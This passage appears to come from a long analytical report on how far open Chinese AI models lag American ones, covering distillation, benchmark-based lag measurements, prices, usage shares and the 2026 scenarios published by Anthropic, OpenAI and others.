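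One explanation is that R1's written reasoning includes its own mistakes and corrections. A student model trained on thousands of passages in which R1 identifies an error and starts again can learn to do the same. Taboga argues that imitation transfers a teacher's answers but not its ability to recover from mistakes, which is true when the student is trained on polished answers. The student's ability to learn from written reasoning also explains why providers hide their models' reasoning, which Taboga calls the most valuable thing to imitate.

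Mathematics is an easy case for distillation, though, because the student model receives no new input while it solves a problem. An agent that repairs software or operates a computer gets back error messages and changed files after each step, and which ones it sees depends on its own mistakes. Taboga's argument applies most strongly to such agents, and Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax were mainly trying to copy agentic work. The two companies could still have gained from copying it by starting with imitation and then using reinforcement learning to teach their models to recover from mistakes.

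The table also shows a limit unrelated to long tasks. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, the smallest model scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can imitate a large model's reasoning much more easily than it can store the large model's knowledge.

### Whether the volumes are too small

Lambert thought in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens.

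However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are almost a fifth of the number of examples it used to train all its small models, and 150 times as many as the Stanford-led group used for s1. A better reason to expect little effect is that DeepSeek already had its own strong reasoning model by then, so it had less to learn from each example.

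The September counts greatly weaken the argument from volume. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made more than five times as many exchanges each day in July as in the whole campaign reported in February. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the data used to pre-train V3. But nobody has published how long these exchanges were or how many were used for training.

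This data also costs money. At $25 per million tokens, the list price Taboga gives for output from Claude Opus 4.8, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost about $4 million to $10 million. Much of the text would have been input, which is cheaper, so the true cost was probably lower. It could still be as much as the $5.6 million for V3's final training run, and a figure covering only the final run would exclude it.

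### Estimates of how much distillation contributes

The best attempt to quantify the savings from distillation is Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on how companies with a tenth of the leader's compute keep up. It estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings are much larger on narrow tests. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute for their scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less for their scores on MATH.

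The evidence for broad abilities is thin, and Epoch AI describes its conclusion as a weak guess. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's effect. In another example, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, although GPT-5-mini does worse on other tests.

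Epoch AI is even less convinced that spreading knowledge could close a tenfold gap. It cites research suggesting that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by only 2 to 3%. Leaders can also learn from what followers publish. Reasoning models may be an exception. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1's took ten times as many. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic replicated the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, a capable laboratory mainly needed to know that the method worked.

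Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts the importance of distillation more than Epoch AI does. Beren argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model must train on its own attempts. Another company's outputs mainly help it get started, and R1-Zero showed that a model can start without them. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same, but they use American models because it is cheaper and less trouble. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, so the view is informed but not disinterested.

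R1-Zero supports Beren's point for mathematics, where a program can check contest answers instantly. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because developers now want models that can work for hours with software tools. Good training environments for office work are hard to build, and the leader's model can help write them.

Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, and the effort they put in suggests that they benefit from it. But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow so closely. The security agencies go well beyond this when they call distillation "core". The published argument for their claim rests on the scale of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies want the data but not how much worse their models would be without it.

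Anthropic uses distillation to defend export controls. It says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so that progress does not show that clever engineering has overcome the chip controls. Lambert gives a reason to take the claim of dependence seriously, because a laboratory that has money but cannot buy enough chips can in effect use someone else's by paying for a model's outputs. He still doubts that distillation is crucial, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts, which no other model can do for it.

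### What happens if the leader restricts access

Suppose distillation lets a follower match a model using 1/*s* of the compute it would otherwise need. If the leader cuts off access completely, the follower must either pay *s* times as much or wait until its effective compute has grown *s*-fold. The table applies this to the earlier example of a follower who pays $35 million nine months after the leader, assuming this price depends on distillation. The waiting times come from the lag formula used for *AI 2027*, with *s* as the compute gap and effective compute growing 4- to 16-fold a year.

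| Saving from distillation (*s*) | Cost without access | Extra wait on the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times, a small effect | $42 million | 1 to 2 months |
| 3 times | $105 million | 5 to 10 months |
| 5 times | $175 million | 7 to 14 months |
| 10 times, more than Epoch AI thinks likely | $350 million | 10 to 20 months |

A three- to fivefold saving would matter a great deal in a scenario with a six-month lead. Anthropic thinks that stopping distillation and tightening chip controls could together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even in the bottom row, any large company could afford to catch up.

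A complete cut-off is unlikely, so the table shows the most a leader could gain. Lambert calls API access too basic a product for any leading laboratory to give up, and Toner warns that tighter checks also block legitimate customers. A leader could instead keep its best model private, but it would lose that model's revenue.

Followers can also learn from models other than the leader's. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have struggled to make use of stronger teachers. Open-weight models are good enough to teach from. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. An open model also provides its full token probabilities, so it can score every token of a student's own attempts. This addresses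 Taboga's problem because the student gets guidance on its own mistakes. So once one follower has matched a closed model and published the weights, restricting access to the original does little to slow the others.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, because companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products. That data advantage is plausible for video and consumer data, but less so for examples of long software tasks.

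### What would settle it

In the most direct test, a developer would fine-tune two copies of one base model, the first on the leader's outputs and the second on human-produced material and the model's own filtered attempts, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the first copy does better, the developer would add compute to the second until it catches up. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is *s*. The evaluation should include long tasks and subjects that the leader's outputs did not cover, because copying can raise a benchmark score without improving much else.

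Two rough comparisons by DeepSeek suggest that large models need a teacher much less than small ones do, at least in mathematics. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained far more from imitating R1 than from its own reinforcement learning, while R1, which started from worked examples, barely beat R1-Zero, which had none. However, R1's first examples came from R1-Zero, so the second comparison does not show what a better teacher would have added. Base models free of other models' reasoning are also hard to find now. Beren doubts that even Microsoft, which recently tried to train reasoning from scratch, removed all of it from its data.

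Anthropic's new safeguards offer a natural experiment. In October the company said that, in early results, they had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese models depend heavily on Claude, the companies that used it most should now fall further behind on agentic coding than those that used it little. They should also fall further behind on agentic coding than in mathematics, where they have many other teacher models. If they keep pace, either *s* is small or they have found substitutes. Data they collected before the change will delay any effect, so models released by early December 2026 are too early to show one.

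## Open Chinese models and the measured gap, mid-2025 to December 2026

DeepSeek's V4 model was two months behind the best American models in April 2026, according to the company's own test results. US government testers put the gap at eight months. Both figures could be right, because the measured lag depends on the choice of tests, starting dates and models.

### Counting the days

A lag compares the best open model on a given day with the history of closed models:

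$$\text{lag}(D) = D - T(S_D)$$

Here *S_D* is the score of the best open model available on day *D*, and *T* is the day a closed model first reached that score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to major open models released since 2024. He used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, which puts models from different years on one scale. He dated each open model from the day its weights became public and compared it only with closed models already available to the public.

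| Open model | Developer | Weights published | Lag on that day | Closed model released that many days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
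| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

(Raschka names the last two closed models. The release dates point to the other three.)

A model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so figures for the day of release show the lag at its smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days at release to 93 by 3 December. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's. If no better open model had come out in between (some did), the lag would have climbed from 95 days to 195 over that period, averaging 145.

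The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, so the lag was 84 days for its paying customers. Raschka also notes that companies may have had models with these scores before releasing them. This is true of Chinese companies too, so it distorts the comparison only if one side waits longer to release, as Heim and Huang believed American companies did.

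### Whether R1 was unusually close

By Raschka's count, R1 was further from the frontier than Llama 3.1 405B had been six months earlier, and further than both Kimi models were in 2026. R1 differed from Llama in price and country of origin.

However, a small difference in score can change the count substantially. R1's 130 days are measured from the release of o1-preview. If R1 had scored slightly higher, it would probably have been compared with the full version of o1, which came out on 5 December 2024, and its lag would have been 46 days. The choice of test can also matter a lot. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, but in 2024 Epoch AI judged it equal to the first version of GPT-4, which was then 16 months old.

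A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, contradicts Raschka on R1. It draws on about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release. So R1 may have been closer than any open model before or since, or it may have been fairly ordinary. R1 differed from Llama much more clearly in price and origin than in how far it lagged.

### One model, six lags

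GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June 2026, best illustrates the problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared it with earlier American models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model's hacking skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a figure based on Artificial Analysis's general index.

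| Who | Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

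GLM-5.2 did worst on tests its developer could not have seen. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On three public sets of school competition mathematics, the three models scored within three points of each other.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed the same pattern. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

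CAISI combines its tests with a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each model *i* has an ability *θ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times V4's. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

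The result also depends on CAISI's choice to give equal weight to cyber, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 14 points on cyber and 17 on abstract reasoning but beat it on all three mathematics tests, so someone who wanted a model only for competition mathematics would have found almost no lag.

### Private tests and a moving index

The LessWrong post finds the same difference across many models. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The obvious explanation is that developers of open models train harder for the public benchmarks.

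In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its Intelligence Index with a version in which 60% of the weight rests on private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro had just entered the old index in fourth place, according to *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026). In the new version, the gap between the best closed model and K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or the old tests had leaked. Even Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, thought the old ranking had overrated them, according to *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (VnExpress, 2026).

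Leaked tests explain at most part of the change. Artificial Analysis also added research tasks in science and dropped several older tests, and a point on the new index differs in size from a point on the old one. Part of the jump may be because Kimi is weaker at science than at office work.

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day of a period, because counting from release days understates it. Open models trailed by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The method favors open models. Epoch AI reruns its index many times on resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. If it required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag would be six months.

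Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows why the rule matters so much. Its central score of 151.6 lies between those of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so it was five to eight months behind. But the plausible range for its score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the central score of GPT-5.5, released three days later.

A short lag would worry governments most in hacking ability, where estimates of the lag are a little longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models.

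A November report by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) concludes that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Its evidence is an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to the assumed six months. It is more worrying that anyone could download this capability so soon, and that removing the model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

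### Benchmarks belong to an era

SemiAnalysis objects to using a single scale to compare models over several years, because a benchmark designed to separate the models of its day stops being informative once every good model scores near the maximum. In August 2026 the firm divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and used different tests for each. For example, it compared Llama-2-70B with GPT-3.5 Turbo on simple word problems and short programming exercises.

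On this view, the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new method and narrowing as others work out what it did. SemiAnalysis found that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it had taken in the previous era. R1 belongs to the second era, which supports Amodei's view that it arrived soon after a new method appeared, when catching up was easy.

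The objection to long series is sound. *How far behind is open-source AI?* warns that its own index, built from today's hard tests, is poor at ranking models from 2023. But SemiAnalysis and Raschka answer different questions. The time needed to match the *first* agent model can halve while followers stay just as far behind the *latest* one, because leaders also improve during the era. And three eras provide only two halvings, too few to project forward.

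One projection of the gap has already failed. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a straight line through the shrinking gap and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

### Who published open models after R1

Meta's Llama models dominated the field before R1. Afterwards, several Chinese companies held the lead at different times. The table lists scores from Epoch AI's general index for some of the main releases.

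| Date | Open model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | R1, updated version | DeepSeek | 142.2 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 145.8 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 140.8 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 145.6 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.2 |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 149.9 |
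| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 |

MiniMax joined them with M2 in October 2025. With this many suppliers, open models would keep improving even if one company went bankrupt or changed its policy, though a Chinese government rule could affect all the companies.

American companies answered with smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss family, its first major open release in years, can run on modest hardware, and so can Google's Gemma models. Nvidia published its Nemotron models with some of their training data. As Taboga points out, a company that earns its money from chips, cloud services or finished products can afford to give a model away. None of these companies published its best model. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, two days after gpt-oss-120b. In April 2026 Meta, whose Llama models had made open weights respectable, released its new flagship, Muse Spark, only as a service.

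The House committees found in November 2026 that the United States had no competitive open model at the price customers wanted. Eleven days later, Amazon published Ergo, the strongest American open model so far. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both parts of the old assumption, that strong open models would be American or would fade, had proved wrong.

### Signs that the best Chinese models may close

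Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus of April 2026 as available only through an API, although Alibaba has released many other Qwen models openly.

Moonshot still publishes its flagship models, but with a delay and on stricter terms. Epoch AI classes Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. K3's licence lets anyone use and modify the model internally, but some businesses that sell access to it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Products that exceed certain user or revenue thresholds must also display its brand. The House committees see this as the start of a planned shift from encouraging adoption through low prices to profiting from users' dependence. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot spent heavily on K3 and did not want other hosting companies to take the customers.

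Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, though the House committees also cite official Chinese policy calling for an open-source ecosystem with international influence. For now the evidence points to stricter licences rather than closure. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro in October without releasing its weights. Some people wondered whether it ever would, but it published them on 4 November.

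### Kimi K3 as a second test

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights on 27 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1. At launch, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

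The first government test came a day later and was less favorable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. These were a few tests in one field, so they do not refute K3's high general ranking.

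K3 was also not cheap, which makes it a useful comparison with R1. Taboga gives the prices and the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index on each model.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of running the index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
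| Kimi K3 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but testing it cost 71% as much because it generated about 130 million tokens, compared with 63 million for the median model. It was also the slowest model in the group. By comparison, R1's price had been about 4% of its rival's.

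Investors reacted at once, but differently than in January 2025. Between 15 and 17 July, Z.ai's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's 17.1%, while Nvidia lost 4.6% and a semiconductor index 5.8%. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private, fell 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga argues that investors saw K3 as the arrival of one more supplier at the existing price. Companies that sold a similar model and had little else to offer had the most to lose. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses outside AI models, fell by about 1%, and Xiaomi rose.

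That explanation fits, but the evidence for it is thin. Chip shares were already falling, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Z.ai and MiniMax had not been listed in January 2025, so nobody knows how R1 would have affected their shares. Z.ai's shares were also unusually sensitive to bad news. CAISI puts the company's value on 17 July, after the fall, at $65 billion, about 600 times its 2025 revenue.

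Within days, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers. Heim had predicted this kind of problem for a country short of chips. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 within a few days, and it overtook K3.

### Replication cost when the follower is not cheap

K3's price does not show that catching up has become expensive, because the price of using a model is a poor guide to the cost of training it. Any company with enough chips could host R1, so competition kept its price close to the cost of running it. K3's licence gives Moonshot some control over its competitors, and a company that is short of chips has a further reason to charge more. State support can lower prices. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing.

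Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek seems to have disclosed what K3 or V4 cost to train. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as V3 did and was trained on the same amount of text, its pre-training would have taken 4.2 times as much computing as V3's and cost about $22 million at DeepSeek's $2 per chip-hour. The true figure could easily be several times higher, because developers now often train on more text, or somewhat lower, because they often use a smaller share of the parameters. Either way, it would be a very small fraction of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter of 2026.

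The evidence is better for the models before K3. Epoch AI estimates how much computing went into some of the models in its index, and two of those are closely matched.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | R1, updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 24 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 |
| Score | 142.0 | 142.2 |
| Training computing (operations) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek matched the score three months later with about an eighth of the computing. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, three months should have saved only a factor of 1.4. Part of the difference may not be real, since outsiders estimated Anthropic's figure and open models tend to do worse on private tests than their general scores suggest. Distillation may account for some of the rest. Still, being a follower seems to have saved more computing than ordinary progress would explain.

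The discount did not depend on much larger training runs either. Between V3 in December 2024 and Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, the estimated training compute of a leading open model less than doubled, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations, while the score rose by 15 points. K3's size suggests that this period of slow growth in compute may be over.

Open weights also save others less than they used to, because the models take more hardware to run. At one byte per parameter, storing the weights alone takes nine 80-gigabyte H100 chips for R1 and 35 for K3. A university can still download K3 for free, but many universities do not have a cluster large enough to run it.

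DeepSeek remained the cheaper option, though it too raised its prices. V4 Pro costs $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, up from $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. An American company could therefore roughly match DeepSeek on price, but only with a small model much less capable than its best.

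### How much people use them

Taboga's figures for the OpenRouter marketplace show a large shift towards open models.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four American companies lost most of their share while their traffic grew nearly fortyfold, so customers were mainly adding new work rather than abandoning them. Their share barely moved in the year after R1, then fell sharply in the next six months. That fits SemiAnalysis's judgement that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on.

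OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly developers who can switch models by changing a line of code, and its figures exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, contracts with cloud companies and models that people run themselves. In July it handled about 8 trillion tokens a day. SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that OpenAI's own API was handling about 20 trillion a day in March. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was handling over 40 trillion a day by August. According to VnExpress, the programmer Dax Raad estimated that one Nvidia server rack costing $6 million to $7 million could have served nearly all of OpenRouter's DeepSeek traffic on 27 October.

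Token shares also differ from spending shares because closed models cost more per token. Taboga cites average 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held in July 2026 and all the other traffic went to open models, the four American companies would have received about 70% of the spending with 23% of the tokens.

American businesses use Chinese models, and sometimes switch to them completely. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the programming tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models, and concluded that much of this use across the economy is hard to trace. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without any of that traffic appearing on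 a marketplace.

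## Scenarios published in 2026 and the scoring of earlier forecasts

By 2026, scenario writers could start from measurements showing that Chinese models were a few months behind American ones. Anyone could download many of the Chinese models. It was less clear whether the gap would last, and the two best-known American developers disagreed. Enough time had also passed to start scoring the forecasts of 2024 and 2025.

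### Anthropic: a lead that depends on policy

In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which expands on the choice between two worlds that Amodei had sketched a week after R1's release. Anthropic expects AI capable of transforming the economy to have arrived by 2028. In one scenario, Washington stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and deters distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, Washington leaves these gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic gives no odds for either scenario.

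The scenario with a short lead is close to the present. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more in May 2026, so the growth to 12 months or more is what needs support. Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns chips. It cites one study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls, and another estimating that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also expects a compute advantage to compound, because companies use compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

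The lag formula used for *AI 2027* gives a rough check. In that formula the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap. If the gap widened from the fivefold one of 2024 to elevenfold, and nothing else changed, the lag would grow by a factor of

$$\frac{\ln 11}{\ln 5} \approx 1.5$$

A lead of 3 to 8 months, roughly what testers measured in 2026, would grow to 4 or 5 months at the low end and 12 at the high end. The rest of Anthropic's longer lead would have to come from stopping distillation. If distillation cuts a follower's compute needs threefold, losing it adds another 5 to 10 months, which brings the total close to Anthropic's range. If distillation saves only a fifth of that compute, the total is about 6 to 14 months. Anthropic's range therefore depends on distillation mattering a great deal, which Lambert and Toner both doubt.

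Anthropic's explanation of cheap replication has changed since R1. Amodei attributed V3's low cost mainly to the ordinary fall in costs across the field. *2028* describes distillation as the way Chinese laboratories get "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost". Both explanations could be right, since they concern different models and the reported distillation campaigns came later. But they have different consequences for policy, because a government can try to punish distillation but cannot stop a fall in costs across the field. Both statements came after R1, so R1 did not prompt the change.

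Open weights are the weak point of the 12-to-24-month scenario. Anthropic treats them as a safety problem because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and in May it thought Chinese laboratories were moving away from releasing weights. Moonshot has since published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro. American companies also publish weights, and Amazon's Ergo was less than six months behind the best closed models at release. If an American company keeps publishing such models, Chinese developers could download one about six months behind the best closed models, however well the chip controls work. For the United States to hold a lead of a year or more in the models each side can *use*, American companies would have to stop publishing strong ones, which Anthropic does not propose.

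### OpenAI: compute and adoption

OpenAI published four scenarios around the turn of the year. Its policy newsletter, *The Prompt* (2025), introduced them as futures, some led by the United States and some by China. Sam Brannen of the company's Intelligence & Investigations team signed the text, *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, which looks two years ahead. According to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, the original diagram plots America's relative computing capacity against the adoption of American AI.

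| Future | US compute | Adoption of US AI | Who has the better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's AI Century | High | High | United States, by a commanding margin |
| The US Standard | Low, as construction slows | High | United States |
| China's AI+ World | High | Low | Not stated, though China gains on cost and customisation |
| Global AI with Chinese Characteristics | Low | Low | China |

In two of OpenAI's four futures, the country that does well on compute attracts fewer users than its rival. In "The US Standard", China builds up its compute, but its models lag and customers trust American companies more. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding chips while other countries choose cheaper Chinese systems. The AI Futures Project had written that everything comes down to compute. OpenAI was spending enormous sums on compute, but its scenarios allow for the possibility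 that other factors also matter.

None of the four futures includes a lead in months or a cost of catching up. They also leave out open weights, which is odd because cheap models that anyone can adapt are the most obvious route to "China's AI+ World". OpenAI's next assessment, for the first anniversary of R1, partly filled this gap. According to the text reprinted by NetEase, OpenAI wrote that export controls had made China's progress on capability uneven in 2025, but that the more decisive change was that China now had many near-frontier models, often open-weight and aggressively priced. At their 2025 peak, Chinese open models accounted for nearly 30% of weekly use on OpenRouter, up from 1.2%.

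The Star's *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China* (2026) reported that the same assessment warned of another shock like R1 and suggested that it might involve hardware. The next release to unsettle investors was a model, Kimi K3.

JPMorganChase describes the contest in terms similar to OpenAI's. The bank says the United States leads in frontier models and advanced computing, and lists China's strengths as its engineers, energy, low-cost models and push to spread AI through its economy.

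### Scenarios organised around other questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, had published a broader set of scenarios in July 2025. *The future of AI* contains five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG's researchers consulted experts, listed the main uncertainties and looked for combinations useful to policymakers. According to CFG, the scenarios show how assumptions about the speed of progress and the concentration of power create different policy problems. The paths include rivalry between countries, a plateau in capabilities and the growing power of a few companies.

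This makes the set a useful check on the American scenarios. If capabilities level off, followers catch up regardless of US chip policy, as they did with handwriting recognition. If a few companies end up with most of the power, it matters less which country they come from. Anthropic and OpenAI both assume that neither will happen before 2028.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks what Beijing would do once a Chinese company had a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. In one scenario, Z.ai publishes such a model, GLM 6. The Party leaves it available but starts licensing later releases according to their cyber abilities as well as their politics. Another scenario includes a Chinese version of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. In both, the Chinese government decides how strong an open model can be.

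The American scenario sets omit that possibility, though it could end the supply of strong Chinese open models faster than any American measure. It had not happened by November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

| Scenarios | American lead | Replication cost | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Six months in mid-2026, two or three in late 2027 | No figure, but the follower needs a large pool of chips | One matches an older public model in early 2026; almost no part later |
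| Anthropic, controls tightened | 12 to 24 months in 2028 | No figure, but higher than now | Not stated |
| Anthropic, gaps left open | A few months in 2028 | "A fraction" of the leader's cost | Cheap Chinese models spread abroad, but the scenario does not depend on open weights |
| OpenAI | No figure; US models ahead in two futures, Chinese in one | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the writers in the table assumes an American lead of several years, as Aschenbrenner did on the condition that the United States guarded its secrets. They are vaguest about replication cost. R1 made that assumption famous, but none of them estimates what a follower would pay in 2028.

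### Interests and objections

Anthropic sells closed models to customers who could switch to cheaper Chinese ones, and both its main proposals target Chinese companies. OpenAI needs power, permits and capital for its data centres, and in its scenarios it describes a slow American build-out as a danger to the country. Each company's recommended policy would also help its business, though that doesn't make its analysis wrong.

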